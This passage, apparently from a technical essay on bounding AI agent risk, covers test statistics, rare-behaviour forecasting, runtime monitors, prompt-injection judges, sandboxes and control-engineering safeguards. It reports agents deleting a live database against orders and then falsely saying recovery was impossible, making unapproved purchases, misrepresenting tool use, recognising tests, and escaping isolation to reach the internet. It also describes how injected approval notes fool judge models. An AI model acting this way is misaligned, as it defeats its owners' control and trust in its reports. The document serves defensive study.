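If n independent trials, each with the same probability p of failure, produce no failures, the usual 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n for large n. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n, and the bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less often than that. This value is exactly 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which for large n is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of interfaces between agents and networks, uses this "rule of three" to choose its sample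 size, planning a few hundred runs for each condition to support a claim that damage occurs in less than 1% of runs.

The table shows what the rule means for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days |

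The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody could establish such a rate by testing alone, because that would take three billion hours without a catastrophe.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. The 130 runs on τ-bench consist of five runs of each of 26 tasks, and an agent tends to get the same result each time it repeats a task. If the result depended only on the task, the 130 runs would provide no more evidence than 26. Zero failures would then put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 11% instead of 2.3%.

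The same problem affects safeguards that rely on several agents. If two agents each miss 1% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one command in 10,000. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, the second agent misses everything the first one misses, and the pair still misses 1% of dangerous commands.

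Estimating the risk of harm that takes several steps requires a different calculation. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous project, such as acquiring its own computing resources. Evaluators often split these projects into milestones and start the agent just before each one. Even if the agent fails every time, they still need to know what it might achieve over a long series of attempts.

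An agent's chance of finishing a task with several milestones depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose there are four milestones, the agent has a 1% chance of passing each one when it tries, and it has 100 tries in total. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress, the four successes can come at any point, and its chance is about 1.8%. An agent that saves its work in files is closer to the second case.

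Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how likely an agent could be to complete a project with four milestones after failing ten times at each one in testing. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of completing the project stays below 1% for up to 169 tries if every failure erases all progress, but for only 10 tries if the agent keeps its progress. These figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test can't check that assumption.

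### Forecasts of rare behaviour

Evaluators can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each trial came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for requests meant to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. A model may refuse such a request every time evaluators try it and still have a small chance of complying. The researchers could often calculate this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

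Let Q(n) be the chance that a model complies with the most dangerous of n requests. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the model complies with the worst of 100 requests one time in a million, and with the worst of 1,000 one time in 10,000. Using natural logarithms, −log Q(n) falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. The model should then comply with the worst of 10,000 requests about one time in 460, and with the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten most dangerous requests in each sample.

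Forecasts of the misuse risk from 90,000 requests, based on a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the numbers of requests tested, the forecast for the worst request was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions in which a model could choose to gain power or avoid being switched off, although answers to such questions may not match what an agent does with real tools. The tests used Anthropic's models from 2024.

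*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure the chance of a harmful answer to a single request. If that chance is one in 10,000, then 500 ordinary samples will probably contain no harmful answers. The researchers sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more readily, and correct for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth. This way, 500 samples are enough to estimate a chance of around one in 10,000.

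OpenAI has tried to forecast how its models will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model replace the last reply. As a forecast, they counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, then counted them again in real conversations after the release. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but made those for earlier models in retrospect.

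In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When the frequency of a kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, the simulation was right 92% of the time about whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

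However, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation, because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation was better at predicting the rates that did change, which are the ones an owner most needs to know about.

Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 in forecasting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software, and expect to reduce them. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues established only after that release that an automated search of simulated conversations would have found it beforehand.

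Agents are harder to simulate, because a single run may involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using the original code and records of earlier calls. A model that tried to tell these runs from real ones picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

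None of this covers the rarest failures. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A service that handles a billion messages a day could produce such behaviour nearly 5,000 times a day.

### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three also assumes that real use resembles the test. Owners can break this assumption without noticing when they change an agent's model, prompt, tools or permissions, and Pan and colleagues warn that such a change may invalidate earlier evidence. Users also make new requests, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens to their forecasts when people change their questions in response to the model.

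A more awkward problem arises if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the records from real conversations. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

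Spotting a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would scheme or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about oversight in general, such as what a grader might want, appeared in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations. These thoughts were also more likely to affect the model's decisions in the tests than in real conversations.

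Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those, but fails 1% of the time when it does not suspect a test. Only about 30 of 3,000 trials would show how it ordinarily behaves, and the chance that it behaves well in all 30 is 0.99^30, or 74%. If it does, evaluators would report a failure rate of at most 0.1%, when the rate in real use is close to 1%. Making the trials more realistic would help far more than adding trials of the same kind. OpenAI's simulated conversations do well on realism, since GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of them as tests.

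Princeton's own study had a related problem. Some file paths given to the agents contained the name of the benchmark, GAIA. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosted a copy of the GAIA questions and looked up the answers. The agents could do this because many GAIA tasks require web access. The researchers have since removed the name from the paths and blocked the common copies.

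### Accidents with real access

Accidents show what agents can do outside tests, but not how often they do it. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports rarely record how much people used the system, so nobody can turn a count of accidents into a rate. The reports are more useful for working out causes.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. As Rabanser and colleagues recount, it deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data.

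Coding agents alter databases all the time, so a destructive command was a foreseeable kind of mistake, although nobody could have predicted that the agent would delete the database on that particular day. The command reached live data because the agent could write to the production database, and the only safeguard was an instruction that the model could fail to follow. The agent's false report about recovery then made the accident harder to handle. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones, which would have limited the damage to test data.

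Rabanser and colleagues believe that systematic testing, such as rephrasing the order not to delete anything, could have revealed this weakness before release. That is plausible if the agent ignored such orders fairly often. If it ignored them once in 10,000 sessions, five runs of each task would almost certainly have missed the problem.

OpenAI's browser agent Operator caused a much smaller loss in February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it was hard to foresee from outside that it would fail to do so. But the purchase also required a shopping account with a saved payment card. Fowler had given Operator access to one, although it didn't need the card to search for prices.

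The cause of a third accident is disputed. In December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services customers use to analyse their spending was unavailable for 13 hours in part of mainland China. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the tool's environment. Amazon called the outage a user error. It said that Kiro normally asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, and that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

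Amazon's explanation shows how the agent was able to delete the environment, but not why it would choose to. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted it, though few would consider that a sensible way to repair a live service. The agent's choice was surprising, but anyone who checked its permissions before it started work could have seen that an outage was possible.

Pan and colleagues describe cyber-security evaluations in 2026 in which agents acted on real systems outside the test, either by getting past their intended containment or by using an available network connection. The evaluators had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards, so these cases are weak evidence of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. It was hard to predict which route an agent would find, but the evaluators could have checked for open connections before they started.

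## Enforcing rules on actions that nobody predicted

Replit's agent was able to delete a live database because the only safeguard was an instruction to the model. A programmer can instead enforce rules with ordinary software, by adding a runtime monitor to the outer loop, which passes the model's requests to its tools. The monitor checks each request before it takes effect and blocks any action that would break its policy, a precise statement of which sequences of actions the agent may take.

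Monitors provide a direct test of the third step in Wolfram's argument, that nobody can guarantee the safety of what nobody can foresee. A monitor restricts A, the set of action sequences that the agent's tools permit, to sequences that obey the policy. If none of these does more harm than the owner will accept, the harm is bounded however the agent chooses its actions. This only helps if a monitor can enforce the policies that owners care about and the agent can still do its job.

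### A monitor with two states

Suppose a company lets an agent read a file of customer records and send messages, but does not want the records to leave the company. It adopts the policy "send nothing after reading the customer file". The monitor needs only two states, because it only has to track whether the agent has read the file. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, used almost the same example in his 2000 paper *Enforceable Security Policies*.

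| State of the monitor | Request to read the file | Request to send | Any other request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread (at the start) | allow, change to Read | allow | allow |
| Read | allow | block | allow |

If the agent sends a message, reads the file, compresses a folder and then tries to send another message, the monitor allows the first three actions and blocks the fourth.

The proof that this always works uses the invariant that the monitor is in the Read state exactly when the agent has read the file. This is true at the start, when the agent has done nothing. Reading the file puts the monitor into the Read state and no action takes it out again, so every step preserves the invariant. The monitor allows messages only in the Unread state, when the agent has not yet read the file, so no message ever follows a read. The proof depends only on the cells of the table, so it holds however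 the agent picks its actions, even if the agent is running Rule 30, obeying an attacker or rewriting its own code.

It may be undecidable whether the agent will ever try to break the policy, because, like HaltHarm, it could run some program T first and try to break the policy only if T stops. The monitor can enforce the policy without an answer to this question. If T never stops, there is nothing to block, and if T stops after a year, the monitor blocks the message then.

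The drawback of this guarantee is that after a single read, the agent can't send anything for the rest of the run, even a message that has nothing to do with customers. The company could start a fresh run for each task, with the monitor back in the Unread state, but it would have to make sure the agent carried nothing over from the last run in its notes or files.

### What Schneider proved

The rule "Send nothing after reading the customer file" is a safety property, meaning a policy that something never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point in a single run. Schneider showed that a monitor that watches one run and can only stop it can enforce safety properties but no other policies. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) explains that this monitor has no information about what the program will do later and must either accept each action immediately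 or abort the run.

Such a monitor must stop every run that breaks the policy without interfering with any run that complies with it. It can't do both if some endless run breaks the policy at no definite moment, so that after any number of actions the run could still turn out to be acceptable. The monitor has to stop this run somewhere, say at the 500th action. But some permitted run begins with the same 500 actions, and the monitor, which has observed nothing else, will stop that one too. The monitor can do both if the policy is a safety property, because every run that breaks such a policy has a first action after which no continuation would be acceptable, and the monitor stops the run just before that action.

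The monitor must also be able to recognise that action. "Never email a program that would delete the recipient's files" is a safety property, because any violation happens at the moment the email is sent. Enforcing it without ever blocking a harmless program would require the perfect checker that the halting problem rules out.

Ray, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, extends these results to AI agents in *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026). Ray's monitor is a gate that allows, blocks or replaces each action the agent proposes. The gate can enforce a policy without interfering with compliant runs if, and only if, the policy is a safety property and an algorithm can recognise each violation when the agent proposes it. This holds for every possible series of proposals, so it requires no assumption about the agent. Replacing actions does not make more policies enforceable, but it can let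 the agent carry on working, for example when the gate turns "delete this file" into "move this file to the recycling folder".

The theorem contradicts the version of step 3 that Wolfram's argument needs. For one large class of policies, people can guarantee that an agent will comply without predicting any of its actions. But that class excludes some policies that people want.

### Requests that nobody answers

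A company may want its agent to answer every customer eventually. This is a liveness property, which means that a run could still satisfy it no matter what has happened so far. A request that has waited ten years might be answered tomorrow, so there is never a point at which the monitor could step in.

With a deadline added, a rule such as "Every request gets an answer within 24 hours" fails at a definite time. Blocking actions still doesn't help, because an agent can break this rule by doing nothing, and the monitor can't stop time from passing. Khoury and Hallé sort actions by what a monitor can do about them. It can both block and insert some actions, only block others, only insert others, and only observe the rest. The monitor can only observe the passing of an hour. A monitor that can send a standard reply in the 24th hour could meet the deadline, though that reply might not satisfy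 the customer.

Other researchers have studied monitors that can delay actions. To enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", such a monitor holds each payment until the agent issues the confirmation, then releases both. Ray shows that a gate that must decide immediately can't enforce this rule. Nobody can retract a payment once the gate lets it through, even if no confirmation follows, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was about to confirm.

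Delay works only if the program can continue without the result of the delayed action. As Khoury and Hallé point out, quoting earlier work, a monitor can't hold back an email until it sees the reply. Agents choose most of their actions after seeing the result of the previous one, so monitors can't delay much of what agents do. A company will usually do better with a stricter policy that is a safety property, such as "no payment before its confirmation", though it will lose any supplier who confirms an order only after receiving the money.

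### Secrets that leak indirectly

Monitors also cannot easily enforce a rule that nothing about a secret may leak. The strict version of this rule, called noninterference, requires that what outsiders can observe be the same whatever the secret is. Suppose that an agent with access to customer records is allowed to send only one fixed message a day, "report ready". The agent can choose the minute at which to send it, and a day has 1,440 minutes, so the timing can carry log₂ 1,440, or about 10.5, bits. Two such messages are enough to reveal a customer's four-digit code.

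Each message looks harmless by itself. Whether a message sent at 9.07 leaks anything depends on when the agent would have sent it if the code had been different, and the monitor has no record of that other run. Khoury and Hallé note that monitors can't in general enforce policies, such as noninterference, that require comparing several runs.

One remedy is a proof about the surrounding software that covers all runs together, as Proofcraft's proof about the seL4 kernel does. The other is a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. If the monitor releases the agent's message only at noon, outsiders learn at most whether there was a message that day, which is one bit, so the four-digit code takes 14 days to leak instead of two. If the monitor also sends a dummy message on days when the agent has sent nothing, outsiders learn nothing from this channel. Other channels may remain, such as how heavily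 the agent loads a computer that outsiders also use.

### Permissions

The simplest monitors have no memory. They allow a program to take the actions on a list and block the rest. Security engineers try to keep such lists short, following the principle of least privilege, which is to give each program only the permissions its job requires. Without the saved payment card, for example, Operator could not have bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, whatever went wrong in its model.

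AI companies apply the principle to their own models. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced "standing privileges" in its research systems, permissions that remain in force whether or not a task needs them. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and changed its network so that taking over one job does not automatically give wider access.

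Least privilege is harder to apply to a general assistant, because whoever sets its permissions doesn't know what it will be asked to do next. If a user says "pay the plumber's bill", the assistant has to read email and make a payment. An attacker may have planted instructions in the email for the assistant to follow, which is called prompt injection. An assistant that can read all email and pay anyone could be tricked into sending the attacker money, but it can't pay the plumber without some access to both email and payments.

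*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, describes CaMeL, a system that sets narrower limits for each request. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this information against a policy before every tool call. An email can therefore supply the amount of a bill but can't add a step to the program.

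Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. That seems a small reduction, but the guarantees are limited. An attacker can still send an email containing false claims, which the assistant will summarise faithfully, and the assistant may still pay a fake bill if the policy allows the payment.

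### Rules that require judgement

Ray's running example is an assistant that handles email and payments under three policies. It must not pay any recipient more than a set amount in a day, and it must send nothing after the user withdraws access. A monitor can check both of these exactly, using a trusted clock, a running total for each recipient and one bit that records whether access has been withdrawn. The third policy forbids emailing personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Checking the list is easy, but whether a message contains personal data depends on its meaning, so the monitor has to rely on a fallible judge, typically another language model.

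Even if a judge misses only 1% of violations, and its misses are independent, an attacker who gets the agent to attempt 50 violations has about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. The owner can make the judge stricter, but it will then block more legitimate actions. Ray shows that the information available about an action sets a minimum false alarm rate for each miss rate, and that combining judges that use the same information cannot lower it.

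Ray had 23 language models judge 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 ordinary and 35 malicious. The chance that a model scored a random malicious instruction as more suspicious than a random ordinary one ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not reliably better. Ray then used half of the examples to set each model's blocking threshold, so as to guarantee a maximum miss rate, and tested the threshold on the other half. To guarantee missing at most 5% of malicious instructions, every model had to block every instruction.

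Even a perfect judge would have had this result because the sample was so small. From n examples, the method can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Half of the malicious instructions is only 17 or 18 examples, so the limit here is at least 5.3%. The results for a maximum miss rate of 10% are more informative. At that setting, Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model that no other judge clearly beat, missed about 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

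Attackers can also write text meant to influence the judge. When Ray added a 16-token note about an administrator's prior approval to the text the judges read, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. Ray also proves an upper limit on the risk of a whole run under such attacks, which rises with each action by the attacker's largest possible gain. If that gain is 20 points, the limit reaches 100% by the fifth action and no longer guarantees anything.

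To test judges in a live system, Ray ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted instructions, first without a gate and then with each of two gates. One gate's judge had 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the other's had 7 billion.

| Gate | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Calls blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% | none |
| 3-billion judge | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% | 78% |
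| 7-billion judge | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% | 12% |

The smaller judge stopped most of the attacks, but the agent completed 29% fewer tasks. A more capable agent might lose more than this one, which failed three-quarters of its tasks even when nothing blocked its actions. The larger judge reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, but its effect on attacks was small enough to be due to chance.

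The smaller judge seems to have succeeded by blocking nearly everything. In a separate test, Ray showed judges pairs of cases with the same action and the same instruction. In one case the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output, where an attacker might have planted it. A judge with 3 billion parameters rated the unauthorised version as worse in 56% of pairs, hardly better than guessing, while a judge with 7 billion parameters did so in 97%.

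Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray compared 389 matched tasks with and without a gate. The smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was there. The larger judge prevented 29, and 22 succeeded only when it was there. In Ray's simple model of how this can happen, two agents behave identically when nothing stops them, but after a block one gives up while the other proposes a new violation. Tests of an agent without its monitor therefore can't establish how well the two will work together. A monitor that applies an exact rule will block the second violation too, so only the agent's usefulness suffers, but a fallible judge may miss that violation.

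### Can a useful sandbox be perfect?

Wolfram told Fridman that he doubted any sandbox is perfect, and his wider argument suggests why. A sandbox must let the agent run programs to be useful. Once the agent can run any program, nobody can work out everything it might do, and some of its actions may bypass the sandbox's restrictions.

The two-state monitor can enforce its rule even on an agent that can carry out any computation, because the agent affects the outside world only through its requests, and the monitor has to check only those. A universal cellular automaton, for example, can simulate any computer but has no way to send an email. The monitor can also be much simpler than the agent, which makes the monitor much easier to prove correct.

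Wolfram's objection is much stronger when the requests are complicated. A monitor has nothing to interpret when a valve accepts only two commands, but a shell accepts whole programs. By Rice's theorem, no monitor can always tell from reading a program whether it will delete the customer database. It is better to monitor the requests that programs send to the operating system. There are endless ways to write a program that deletes a file, but each must eventually send the operating system a request to delete it, and that request is easy to recognise.

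Moving the monitor to a lower level leaves it with less information about what each request means. The operating system can detect that a program is about to overwrite part of a file, but not whether the new figures are fraudulent. The operating system is also a large program, and a flaw in any part that the agent can reach may let the agent escape. Wolfram is therefore right about most sandboxes in use. They consist of millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct, and agents reach them through thousands of different requests.

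Policies can also become too complicated to analyze. Ray considers rules that use two counters, each of which can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Such rules can imitate any computer, so no algorithm can determine, for every set of them, whether it would ever block anything. An owner could install a policy that never blocks anything and have no general way to find out.

Ray also describes a restricted language in which this question is decidable. Its counters can only go up, and rules can compare them only with fixed numbers. If the cap on payments is $1,000, the exact total stops mattering once it exceeds $1,000, so an analysis in whole dollars must consider only 1,002 values (0 through 1,000, and "over 1,000"). The same rule applies to every recipient, so one can stand for the rest. The check can still take a long time in bad cases, but its memory use grows only polynomially with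 the size of the policy. Spending caps, quotas, "log in before access" and "send nothing after the user withdraws access" all fit in this language. Most of the rules about counting and order that a company would want probably do too.

### What a correct monitor can miss

The proof about the two-state monitor covers only actions that somebody has labelled "send". When the agent loads a web page, it sends the page's address to a stranger's computer, and the address can contain a customer's name. If the company forgot to label this as sending, the monitor will work correctly and the name will still get out. Listing the permitted actions is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because it blocks any channel that everybody overlooked. Users will complain if the list leaves out an action they need, but a missing prohibition may go unnoticed.

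Harm can also come from a combination of permitted steps. Under a cap of $1,000 per recipient, an agent can pay $900 to each of 50 recipients and spend $45,000. Tracking and capping the total as well prevents this, but only if the owner thought to do so. Combinations are harder to spot when several agents share the work. Suppose one agent may add suppliers to an approved list and another may pay any supplier on the list, and each agent has its own monitor. If the first agent adds a fraudster and the second pays the fraudster's invoice, neither agent breaks its own policy. The company needs a policy that covers both agents, such as a week's delay before the first payment to a new supplier, and a monitor that tracks both agents' actions.

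This is a small version of Wolfram's worry that a constitution for AIs would have consequences that its writers couldn't foresee. Unlike an instruction such as "act in the company's interest", a policy with a few counters and states is small enough for software to search for the worst sequence of actions it allows. The owner can then decide whether to accept that sequence.

Blocking an action can also cause harm. If an agent has removed the old version of a payment service and the monitor then blocks the installation of the new one, customers can't pay. Ray's theory doesn't account for this harm, because in it a blocked action has no effect outside the agent, so blocking never breaks a safety property. An owner can reduce the danger by checking the whole plan before the agent takes the first step. In a chemical plant or on a power grid, engineers need backup controllers and safe states because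 the process continues after the commands stop.

Finally, the monitor may have flaws. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out three requirements: every access must go through the monitor, the programs it guards must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse thoroughly. The two-state table easily meets the third, but the first two depend on the rest of the system. The proof does not cover an agent that has a second route to the network or permission to edit the monitor's settings. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its own models got past controls intended to isolate them.

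### Withholding the connection

An owner who doubts that a monitor can enforce rules on a connection can leave the connection out. This removes the risk of a mistaken policy or a fooled monitor, and the owner only has to check that no path exists.

OpenAI has moved in this direction for the training of its most capable models. It paused their training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was the second such halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged. It had tightened security and barred internet access by the time it announced that training had resumed (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes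 frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

OpenAI set out its new safety measures in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail. Frontier models now train without a live internet connection, behind three layers of isolation. A sandbox limits each model's permissions, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer that runs it, and a network boundary cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through these barriers.

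If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the system stops the job automatically. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay exists because the servers briefly store the results of their permission checks, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. The servers that run the models enforce the halt, so researchers don't each have to write a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models stop too. Stopping is the right default for research, where an interruption wastes time and money but doesn't endanger anyone.

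In the September case, finding the problem and deciding what to do took much longer than 35 seconds. Monitoring flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began investigating 3 minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job until two and a half hours after that, according to 日本時事新聞. The automatic stop should remove most of this delay when a model reaches the internet, but not when a person has to assess the behaviour.

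A fast halt limits how long an agent can act, but the agent can still do a lot of harm in that time. OpenAI used 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. If each agent made one tool call a second, together they would make 350,000 calls in 35 seconds. Stopping a model's output also doesn't undo what it has done, or necessarily end a program it has already started on another machine. The halt is much more effective when the agents also lack an outside connection, because their calls can then affect only what is inside the boundary.

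OpenAI can train a model without the connection because nobody is using the model for work yet. Before a release, staff start using it for real work, and it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this as a major change in the risk. From then on, the company relies less on isolation and more on the model's own training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Staff who use its coding agent Codex must generally also switch on an automatic reviewer, which assesses actions that look risky and refers them back to the user.

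## Keeping infrastructure within safe limits

A monitor can keep customer records inside a company by blocking the message that would send them out. But a physical process can continue after its controller stops sending commands, as when water keeps flowing into a tank or a car keeps rolling towards a wall. By the time the danger is visible, blocking further commands may not prevent the harm, so the safeguard has to act earlier.

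Control engineers have a standard way to keep a system within safe limits when nobody has verified its main controller, which can be a neural network, a person or anything else. They add a simple, well-understood backup controller and a monitor that switches control between the two. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains the method in detail.

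The monitor needs a definition of the safe set, meaning the conditions from which the backup can still keep the process out of danger. This is smaller than the set of conditions in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. If braking slows a car by *a* metres per second every second, a car moving at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At distance *d* from the wall, it is in the safe set only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. With *a* = 8, the highest safe speed is 40 metres per second at 100 metres from the wall, but only 20 at 25 metres.

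Under the switching rule, the monitor calculates at each step where the main controller's command would take the process next. If that state is inside the safe set, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup takes over. The process never leaves the safe set, because the monitor blocks any command that would take it outside and the backup, by definition, can keep it inside. This argument does not depend on how the main controller picks its commands, so engineers can replace one AI model with another without repeating the proof.

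### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an AI operates the valve that lets water into a tank. The tank overflows at 100 units, water flows in at no more than 2 units a minute, and the valve takes 3 minutes to close. The backup controller can only shut the valve.

While the valve closes, at most 3 × 2 = 6 more units can enter. The true figure is lower because the flow weakens as the valve closes, but it is safer to assume the full 6. The backup must therefore take over when the level reaches 94. If it waits until 95, the tank may overflow.

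The AI may have a good reason to fill the tank to 97, such as a forecast of heavy demand in ten minutes, or it may be obeying an attacker or choosing its commands by running Rule 30. The backup takes over at 94 in every case, because that threshold depends only on the tank, the valve and the flow. This is bounding, like the $200 limit on a prepaid card, but here the limit must be set short of the danger point by as much as the process can move before the backup takes effect.

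Real monitors check the level only at intervals. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy of shrinking the safe set by the maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. If the monitor reads the level once a minute, the water can rise 2 units between readings, so the backup has to take over at any reading above 92.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. If the AI regains control of the valve as soon as the level dips below the threshold, control may switch back and forth between the AI and the backup and wear out the valve. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter. Designers can avoid it by leaving the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as the level falling to 80.

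None of this works if the AI can interfere with the level sensor, the monitor or the backup's control of the valve. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original form of this design protects only against faults in the main controller, and that the monitor and the backup must run correctly in every control cycle. An AI that shares a computer with them could crash that computer and leave the tank unprotected without operating the valve. For a water tank, a separate float switch would be a better monitor than a program on the AI's computer.

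### When the process does not behave as expected

Now suppose a main bursts and the inflow through the valve rises to 5 units a minute. The backup takes over at 94, as designed, but the valve takes 3 minutes to close and lets in up to 15 more units. The tank holds only 100, so up to 9 units spill over the side.

Every component worked, and the AI may have done nothing wrong. The guarantee failed because it depended on a prediction that the inflow would never exceed 2. The engineers had to predict the process instead of the controller. That is usually easier, because a pipe has a fixed diameter, whereas an AI controller might search for gaps in the rules. It is also much easier to establish an upper limit on the flow than to forecast it.

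Engineers can plan for a burst main by assuming an inflow of 5, which lowers the threshold to 85. If they assume 20, the threshold is 40 and most of the tank goes unused. A flow meter would let them keep the threshold at 94 in normal conditions and lower it to 85 when the flow increases, but the meter doesn't help if the main bursts when the level is already 93.

An untrusted controller's freedom depends on how precisely engineers know the safe set. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) presents a monitor meant to increase this freedom for mobile robots that follow a path. The monitor works out the safe set for the robot's current situation during the run, and it can choose among several backup controllers. The robot stayed safe when the researchers introduced faults, and also when its main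 controller had learned to drive by imitating examples.

For complicated processes, it may be impossible to write down the safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the condition the main controller's command would lead to, and accept the command only if the manoeuvre ends somewhere safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that with such checks, even the backup doesn't have to be proven safe. If the backup fails to produce a safe plan, the monitor rejects the command and follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, groups of F-16 fighter aircraft provably avoided collisions among themselves even though their neural networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The simulation has to be accurate, though, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its accuracy may fall as the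 manoeuvre gets longer.

### A fighter aircraft and a cooling plant

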